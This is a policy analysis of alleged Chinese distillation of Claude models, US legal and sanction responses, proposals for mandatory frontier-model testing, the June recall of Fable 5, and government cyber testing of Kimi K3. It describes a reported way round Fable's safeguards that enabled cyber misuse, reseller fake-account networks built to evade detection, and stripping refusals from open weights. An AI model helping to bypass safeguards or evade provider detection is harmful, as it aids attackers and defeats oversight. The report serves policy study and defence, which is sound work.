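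The ministry has a point about timing. Fable was available only from 9 to 12 June and again from about the start of July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it had about 18 days with Fable. At the pace Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, 640,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected over 11 million answers in that time. That is plenty for fine-tuning, given what DeepSeek achieved with 800,000. But Moonshot also had to train on the answers and test the result, and it can't have built the underlying model from Fable in that time. If the charge is true, Fable helped with K3's last stage of training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for much longer.

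The government gave its fullest account on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models that several of these companies had allegedly copied. They repeated that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

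Outsiders can check some of the lists, which contain mistakes. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 that January. The 18 models listed for Moonshot include Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image twice, once under its nickname, "Nano Banana". They also include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone build on it. These errors are a reason not to trust the details without seeing the records, but they don't show that the accusation is false, since officials may have merged records from several years.

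The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The number is easy to misread, but DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and an embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

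### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies made a stronger claim, which they inferred from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that also estimated chip smuggling, argues that Chinese labs keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research.

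On the other side, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab, even though it supports sanctions and a stronger claim would help its case. Reuters found the same split in November. An unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

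A small amount of well-chosen text at the end of training can change a model's abilities a lot, as the R1 experiment showed, so the number of exchanges alone can't settle how much distillation helped. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would be about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion on which it trained Kimi K2. Even so, by the standard of the R1 experiment, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba had more than enough answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude look too few to explain much, unless it took far more from other companies.

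Distillation probably matters a great deal for coding and tool use, where Anthropic says the labs concentrated, and much less for other abilities. Claude's answers could not have replaced the work of designing K3, running its main training and making it work across thousands of chips. Distillation also requires a student model that is already good. Just Security is right that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but engineering could still account for most of them.

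*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that if a company hides a statistical pattern in its model's answers, it can later detect that another model was trained on them, even when they made up only 5% of the training text. The test works best when the suspect model's weights are public, as K3's are. If Anthropic marks Claude's output this way, it could support the charge against Moonshot without publishing customer logs. Better defences against distillation will also provide a test of how much Chinese labs relied on it. One source already partly blames these defences for the delay to Z.ai's model. If other Chinese labs slow down in coding but not in, say, general knowledge, distillation probably accounted for much of their earlier progress in coding.

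### Why Anthropic says no company can stop it alone

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The labs allegedly reach it through resellers who run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller opens another. Each account's usage also looks normal. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 a day per account, which a programmer could easily send. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding the distillers is like looking for needles in a haystack.

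A single developer sees only part of a distillation campaign, because a lab can spread its requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini, or reach Claude through another company's cloud. The developers could compare suspicious addresses and prompts, but because they are competitors, their lawyers worry that sharing might break antitrust law. Just Security suggests that the government promise not to treat such sharing as a violation, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. This would take little effort and would probably do some good.

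Closing accounts wouldn't reach the whole market. Uren describes a supply chain, first profiled by Zilan Qian for ChinaTalk, that serves Chinese students, professors and programmers as well as AI labs. Sellers provide foreign phone numbers and false documents, and some recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Customers pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because sellers also sell logs of customers' conversations with Claude to model makers. A lab that buys the logs doesn't need an account, so Anthropic can't cut it off by closing one.

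Anthropic could stop most of this distillation if it accepted enough inconvenience for its customers. The shutdown in June presumably stopped all distillation of Fable, along with all other use. Short of a shutdown, Anthropic could require strict identity checks for every account. When it says that no company can solve the problem alone, it means without inconveniencing customers more than it is willing to.

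### What the law can do

Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, so it could sue for breach of contract. It would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then collect from a company whose assets are mostly in China. The damages might also be small, since even at Fable's list price, 28.8 million answers of 3,000 tokens would cost about $4 million. And someone who buys logs from a reseller never agreed to the terms.

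Trade secret law is more promising but harder to apply. American law protects valuable information that its owner tries to keep secret. It treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get that information, but it allows reverse engineering. Claude's weights are secret, but the distillers didn't take them, and Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people. Anthropic's best case would concern Claude's hidden reasoning, which the company tries to protect.

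Export controls don't fit distillation either. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, quotes Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." An API is the interface through which other programs use the model. Commerce can still punish a lab by putting it on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send it. The Treasury can go further under the emergency-powers law by freezing a company's American assets and forbidding dealings with it. That would hurt Alibaba far more than a start-up such as Moonshot, because Alibaba has American business and investors.

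The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before Congress, would apply these tools to distillation. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the sellers of fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would then publish a list, and officials would vote on which of the companies to add to the Entity List. The president could also choose to impose sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously on 22 April. The bill's main advantage is that it would require the government to report regularly and publicly on each lab's methods. So far, the dispute has relied on the claims of the companies that complained.

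### What the government had done by December 2026

The government had issued far more accusations than penalties. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had prepared to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Bessent's July threat had led to no listings by mid-October. Supporters of the model theft bill hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished.

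The toughest step was the November rule on rented chips, which partly met Anthropic's June request that Congress respond to distillation by restricting China's access to computing power. But the rule covers companies headquartered in China whether or not they have distilled anyone's models. A lab that stopped distilling would get no relief, so the rule can't deter distillation, though it may make the reinforcement learning step more expensive. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* had called for a closer link between distillation and compute restrictions, and for specific ways to hold companies accountable.

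Uren doubts that anything short of a total cut-off will work, because the resellers make too much money and Washington has too little leverage. He is probably right that nothing less would stop distillation completely. Making it slower and more expensive is a more modest goal, which better detection seems to have partly achieved already.

### Normal practice and innocent customers

Almost everyone in the dispute, including Anthropic, Kratsios and the three security agencies, agrees that distillation is a normal technique. China's Commerce Ministry agrees and adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but it gives no examples. Cursor's Composer, the best-known American product based on a Chinese model, started from Kimi's published weights, which is not distillation.

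Anthropic's complaint is about fraud and scale, and a law's effects would depend on which of the two it relies on. A graduate student who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers may also be breaking Anthropic's terms. If any breach of terms counted as theft, AI companies could in effect write the law and use it against American start-ups. A rule limited to false identities and very large volumes would not apply to the student but would still cover everything described in Anthropic's February post.

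Detection has a similar problem. In September the agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it. The rarer distillers are, the larger the share of flagged customers who are innocent. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 23,750 distillers and 99,750 innocent accounts, so about four out of five flagged accounts are innocent. Some will belong to researchers and testing firms, because a benchmark also consists of thousands of similar prompts. Asking flagged customers for identification would be fairer than secretly giving them worse answers.

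Sanctions could also harm companies that had no part in distillation. Cloud companies worry about the cost of checking customers, and American firms that have built products on a sanctioned lab's open weights might not know whether they could keep using them. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods. Without them, a penalty for distillation would be close to the ban that Amodei opposes.

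### The copyright objection

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics brought this up as soon as Anthropic accused the Chinese labs. BestHub's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Labs of Large-Scale Distillation Attack* collects some of the reaction and mentions a separate $3 billion suit over more than 20,000 songs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that many American AI companies face claims that they trained on other people's work without permission.

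The objection is a strong one against calling distillation "theft". Anthropic trained Claude partly on text whose writers never agreed to it, and now complains that others are training models on Claude's output. The Chinese labs or their resellers at least paid something for the answers. Anthropic can't rely on copyright law either, since US copyright protects only what humans write.

Still, Anthropic could use a distinction from the court case. Before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic paid for how it had got the books. By the same reasoning, a company might be allowed to learn from Claude's answers but not to get them through fake accounts. But the book case ended in a payment, and Anthropic wants the government to treat Alibaba's alleged conduct as a national security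 matter. For that it needs the argument about military use, because the argument about stolen property supports only damages.

Amodei writes that an authoritarian state backs the distillation operations. The three agencies presumably had access to intelligence, but they wrote only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the operations.

### Amodei's remedy and the open letter's

Amodei says the letter's "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" are the same measure as his own. He is right about the proposals as written, since neither would restrict ordinary distillation or use distillation as grounds for banning open weights.

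Anthropic and the signatories are further apart on who should act. The signatories' phrase suggests relying mainly on contracts, lawsuits and perhaps paid licences for training on a model's output, with a lesser role for government. Anthropic asked Congress for penalties and for limits on China's computing power. The signatories also limit their remedy to "unlawful" copying, but what that covers is unsettled, because nobody has established that distilling a model through its public service does more than breach a contract. Their approach would work quite well between two American companies but badly against a lab in Beijing that buys its data from a reseller.

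Amodei's approach could affect that lab, but he doesn't say what penalty he wants, how much proof the government should require, or what should happen to a distilled model whose weights are already public. Sanctions might persuade Alibaba to stop, but they wouldn't change K3, which anyone can now download and use to train another model.

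## Mandatory safety testing for open and closed models

Amodei's third measure, mandatory testing, is meant to deal with misuse and misalignment, while chip controls and action against distillation are meant to slow a rival state. In the one paragraph on testing in Anthropic's July post, he says he wants all sufficiently capable models tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He doesn't say who would run the tests or what would count as failing.

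On 10 June, nearly seven weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had covered some of this in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal mainly for the US federal government. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same day, argues for the framework. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs before airlines can fly them.

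### What Anthropic proposed in June

The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending. They would cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei left automated research out of the July post.

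A covered developer's duties would work roughly like this:

1. It publishes a safety framework explaining how it evaluates and reduces the four risks, and certifies each year that it has complied.
2. When it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one, it publishes a system card with the test results.
3. At least every six months it publishes a risk report on the models it offers, and on any much riskier ones it uses internally.
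4. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer reads the unredacted report, examines the most capable models and publishes a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.
5. A government agency reads all these documents and can act if it finds a violation.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to stop a model, and offers options instead of a single recommendation. In the main option, the agency could act if the developer hasn't published the required documents, if the evaluator was biased or unqualified, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards active. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

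Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every penalty, with a fast track for imminent dangers. They could also forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited review.

Under those limits, no official could decide that a model is too dangerous. The developer and an evaluator it hires would make that judgement, which gives companies a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognizes this problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

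The proposal also has no pass mark. An aircraft maker knows in advance that a wing must survive one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. AI evaluators have no such number for "significant risk", so two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it passes.

### Tests before release and reviews every six months

Under the framework, a developer must have its own test results ready when it releases a stronger model, but it doesn't need an outside opinion by then. Suppose it publishes a risk report on 1 January and releases the model on 1 February. The next report is due on 1 July, so people could use the model for five months before an evaluator had to review a report that covers it.

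Reviewing a model after release may be acceptable if the model is closed, because the developer can add filters or withdraw it if the review finds problems. If the developer published the weights in February, a bad review in July would serve only as a warning, because the developer couldn't withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

One of the penalties would also work differently for open and closed models. A developer that must stop deploying covered models "until the developer corrects the violations" can fix or withdraw a closed model. It can't withdraw published weights, so if those weights turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, the penalty, read literally, would bar it from ever releasing another covered model, even a closed one. Anthropic probably didn't intend this. Its section on developers' duties never mentions open weights, and the rules seem written for models that stay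 on the developer's servers.

Amodei's July wording is much better suited to open models, because outside testing can prevent harm from published weights only if it is finished before publication. His June essay is closer to the July post than to the framework. In it, he writes that models should be tested and audited, and that the release of any that fall short "should be blocked or reversed."

### Who would be covered

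The framework might not have covered Kimi K3. Estimates of its training compute range from about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the compute threshold, to about 3 × 10²⁵. Moonshot would also have to meet one of the financial thresholds, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. Renting the 20,000 Hopper chips it reportedly uses would cost about $440 million a year, assuming $2.50 per chip per hour. Moonshot would have to spend about $560 million more on salaries and other chips to reach the $1 billion threshold.

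Alibaba would more clearly meet the revenue threshold, even if only a small part of its cloud and AI revenue comes from AI. Kahn reports that the company wants to quintuple that combined revenue to $100 billion a year, which implies that it is now about $20 billion.

An American start-up that fine-tunes K3 for law firms and earns $40 million a year would be exempt. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Kimi model and announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Whether the rules cover Anysphere depends on whether Moonshot's training compute counts towards Composer's total, which Anthropic doesn't specify.

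A university with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months of continuous training but would be far below both financial thresholds. It could also download K3, remove the refusals and publish the result without having any duties under the framework.

| Developer | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Meets a financial threshold | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, with Kimi K3 | Borderline, probably yes | Unknown | Unclear |
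| Alibaba | Very probably | Yes | Very probably |
| Anysphere, with Composer 2 | Only if Kimi's training counts | Yes | Unclear |
| Start-up fine-tuning K3 | Only if K3's training counts | No | No |
| University with 1,000 H100s | Possible in about ten months | No | No |

The financial thresholds protect small companies, but a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has little money. In July Amodei called for testing "all sufficiently capable models", which would include K3 if it is capable enough, whatever Moonshot earns. Anthropic concedes in the framework that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as training gets cheaper. K3, released five weeks after the framework, suggests that such a threshold already made sense.

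### Weights published in China

The thresholds don't exclude foreign companies, so a large Chinese lab that does business in the United States could be a covered developer. But as Axios pointed out the day after K3's launch, American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release of an open-weight model. They could fine Moonshot, but they would struggle to collect unless it had American assets or customers.

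The government has more power over Americans. It could forbid American cloud companies to host a covered model until someone has tested it, or order Hugging Face to remove the files. But this would restrict American companies' use of Chinese models, a measure Amodei calls useless in the same post. It would burden law-abiding businesses without stopping the attackers.

Unlike a ban on Chinese models, the restriction would depend on a test that a Chinese model could pass, and it would apply equally to an untested American model. But if Moonshot refused to cooperate, a testing law enforced in this way would still be a ban for a company that wanted to use K3. Amodei praises industry proposals to test the most capable models regardless of country but doesn't mention this consequence.

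Moonshot's refusal might matter less than it seems, because anyone can test published weights. The government or an American company hosting K3 could run the tests. They would learn what the model can do and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but not how Moonshot trained it or whether the company has stronger models it hasn't released. The results would help a bank decide whether to use K3, but testing after the weights are published would be too late to keep them from an attacker.

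### Whether one standard can be neutral

Anthropic wants the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. Suppose the standard limits expected harm, calculated as p × h × T, where p is the chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, h is the harm that ability would cause each month, and T is the number of months the model stays available to attackers. T is 1 if a closed developer notices the problem and fixes it within a month, and 24 if published weights stay useful to attackers for two years.

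If the limit is 0.05 × h, the closed model passes if the testers are 95% sure they missed nothing. The open model passes only if they are about 99.8% sure, because 5% divided by 24 is about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but any standard based on total harm will require more certainty about a model that nobody can withdraw.

On the All-In podcast on 21 August, David Sacks called the proposals a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks expects voluntary testing to become law, and regulators to then apply one safety standard to open and closed models. Open models might fail that standard because nobody can monitor them centrally or roll them back, and the government could then have them "shut off".

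Sacks is right that mandatory testing would likely amount to a ban on open weights for very capable models today, because a test that accounts for attackers has to ignore safeguards that anyone can remove.

The argument that mandatory testing is a risk standard also starts from the fact that released weights can't be recalled. Regulators scrutinize plans to release a genetically modified insect into the wild more closely than plans to keep one in a laboratory, because nobody can recapture the insects once they are released. On this view, the law would prohibit releases above a certain level of irreversible danger, and developers could still release open models that stay below it.

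Both descriptions can be true of the same law, so the label matters less than whether the danger is real and whether the rule gives an open developer any way to pass. Anthropic's framework is weak here. Its test is whether models "as deployed" pose a significant risk, taking "active safeguards" into account, but it is unclear whether evaluators should judge K3 with or without its removable safeguards.

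A rule could also depend on how much a new release adds to the danger. If attackers can already download a model that does the same things, another one changes little. Anthropic made this argument in June to defend its own product, Fable 5, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws. Open-weight developers should be allowed to make the same argument, but the framework has no provision for it.

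American developers might also have a constitutional objection to needing permission to publish weights. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption source code, and a federal judge treated the code as protected speech. Weights are harder to defend on that ground because people can't read them.

### The recall of Fable 5

Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the government showed how quickly it can stop a closed model. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic.

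*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. That rule fits the transfer of model weights well, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. It is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export at all, since the government hasn't traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as one.

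The two sides also disputed the facts. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

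Officials restored access to Mythos for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That is consistent with the framework, which would have required written findings and allowed a quick appeal. But the framework's limits could also delay action, because an agency could act only on an assessment by the developer or an evaluator. The reported discovery came from a business partner a few days after launch. If it had been as serious as Sacks claimed, the agency would still have had to wait for the developer or an evaluator to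 agree. Lawmakers who adopt Anthropic's limits would need to combine them with its fast court procedure, or the agency will be slowest to act in an emergency.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The Trump administration had not planned to stop models this way. In January 2025 it revoked a Biden order that included a scheme for developers to share safety-test results with the Commerce Department, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. When officials prepared a new testing order in May 2026, Sacks warned Trump that even voluntary vetting could become a licensing system in practice, according to a Politico story cited in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump backed off, then signed an order on 2 June.

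Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

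Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, mostly funded by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would set benchmarks and call any model above a certain score "Frontier-class". Labs would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US market.

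Hassabis's threshold is better than Anthropic's for a case like K3 because it depends on what a model can do rather than on its developer's finances. Hassabis writes that the scheme could apply to models from any country, open or closed, and would exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. Amodei was almost certainly referring to this plan in July. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark had called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

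A body like this would probably need a new law. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations. Even so, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that the White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

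On 4 August officials showed companies the framework that the June order had called for. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. The administration kept the text secret, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds.

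| Proposal | Models covered | Compulsory | Outside review before release | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Chosen with a classified cyber benchmark | No | Up to 30 days | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, 10 June | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, from large developers | Yes | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Hassabis, 14 July | Above set benchmark scores | Eventually | Up to 30 days | Could be included |
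| White House, 4 August | Closed, state of the art, security risk | No | 30 days | Excluded |

The August exclusion avoids a de facto ban on open models by not testing them at all. The drawback is that if an open and a closed model were equally dangerous, the government would examine only the closed one, even though the open one can't be withdrawn after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that the exclusion could boost Chinese open-source companies. But the scheme is voluntary, so it couldn't have compelled Moonshot to do anything even without the exclusion.

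The exclusion may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Sacks's prediction about licensing had meanwhile largely come true for closed models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one December bill, which would require approval before release, as in effect formalising what the administration was already doing. It also reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

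### State laws and the bills in Congress

States adopted binding rules first, and Anthropic supported the main ones in California, New York and Illinois. Most of them require disclosure. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the one Anthropic proposed, and current estimates put K3 well below it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers. Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days.

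Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. A company can still publish a model's weights the week after an audit ends, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's six-monthly review.

Anthropic argues that Congress shouldn't override such laws unless it passes something at least as strong as the framework. In September that looked unlikely. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026). More than a dozen campaign groups, including ARI, objected in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory independent audits and standards set by government, with states free to go beyond them (ARI, 2026).

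By then, Anthropic was no longer alone in calling for mandatory testing. OpenAI, which had signed the letter for open weights in July, asked Congress for mandatory capability-based rules, including evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

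Three serious bills had been proposed by 4 December. Two House Democrats and a Republican had published an outline of one, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR is the strictest because a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. That requirement is much stronger than Anthropic's June framework and closer to what Amodei asked for in July.

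### Queues and the race with China

Sacks's other objection is that testing would cause delays. In August he wrote on X that a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the state office that issues driving licences) would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He added that it would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". In June he put America's lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

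Whether queues form depends mostly on staff. Suppose developers submit 60 covered models a year at random times, and a team needs 30 days on average to review one. A standard queueing formula gives these average waits before a review begins:

- With five teams, more than a year.
- With six teams, about 16 days.
- With eight teams, under two days.

Five teams can in theory test 60 models a year, but they never clear the backlog from a busy month. So Sacks's fear is realistic for an underfunded agency, and Anthropic writes that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. But a few more teams would fix the problem, and they would cost little compared with the billions that companies spend on training. The objection applies most to MONITOR, and also to the July post and to Hassabis's plan once it becomes compulsory. It barely applies to the June framework, where models don't wait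 for a review.

A 30-day review would probably set American developers back less in the race with China than Sacks implies. It would take up 11 to 17% of a six-to-nine-month lead, but the delay wouldn't grow with each model, because every release would come just a month later than it otherwise would. Developers could also keep training the next model during the review. Chatham House criticizes restrictions just before release on related grounds, saying they do nothing to slow development at the frontier.

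A delay would also slow Chinese labs if they depend on distillation, because they can't query a model that isn't on sale. American companies would still lose a month of revenue per model, and customers might try Kimi during that month.

Kahn replies that China already regulates AI more strictly than America in some areas, such as labelling AI-generated content. He could have added that, since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The assessment deals largely with forbidden political content, so it cannot replace testing for biological or cyber risks, but Chinese labs have kept pace despite having to wait for official approval. Kahn also suggests that the American government could exempt models made for national security, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea.

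Sacks makes a stronger argument when he says that a rule only Americans follow can't protect the world from open-weight models. Amodei agrees, which is why he says testing must be global.

### Whether China would take part

Amodei is hopeful because China also fears AI-made biological weapons, but these are only one of the four risks in the framework. His June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, with other countries joining over time. This would make it harder to get China to test for the other three risks, because Beijing would be adopting tests designed by governments that are trying to keep it behind.

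A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Amodei's proposals as partly "a strategic instrument for building corporate credibility". Chinese officials would be even more suspicious if testing required sending unreleased weights to an American evaluator, and the US government would be very unlikely to send Claude's weights to China.

Chatham House wrote in July that the AI race makes it hard to agree on safety, despite promising signs of talks. After a September summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither announcement mentioned tests that a lab must pass before it publishes weights.

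A more realistic arrangement would have each country test its own labs' models against a shared protocol, starting with biology, and publish the results. Open weights would make those results easier to check. If a Chinese regulator said that a new Kimi model couldn't help anyone make a virus, American testers could download it and repeat the tests the same week, while China would have no equivalent way to check Claude. The American testers might be too late to prevent harm from that model, but they would know whether to trust the regulator about the next one.

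## Kimi K3 and whether released weights can be made safe

Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July post that testing should settle whether open models carry more risk and whether anyone can reduce that risk. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which contained the first official results for K3, had come out four days earlier, on 23 July. Moonshot had launched the model but not yet published its weights.

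### K3's hacking ability

The two institutes used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

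| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports the American average on ExploitBench and notes that the institutes did not name the models included in it. K3 beat GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but fell far short of the leading closed models.

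K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. But that assumes failed attempts have no consequences, which is mostly false outside the simulation. The simulation, The Last Ones, has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted way in.

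The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Ordinary customers get closed models with the safeguards on, so the weaker Chinese model could be more useful to an attacker without special access.

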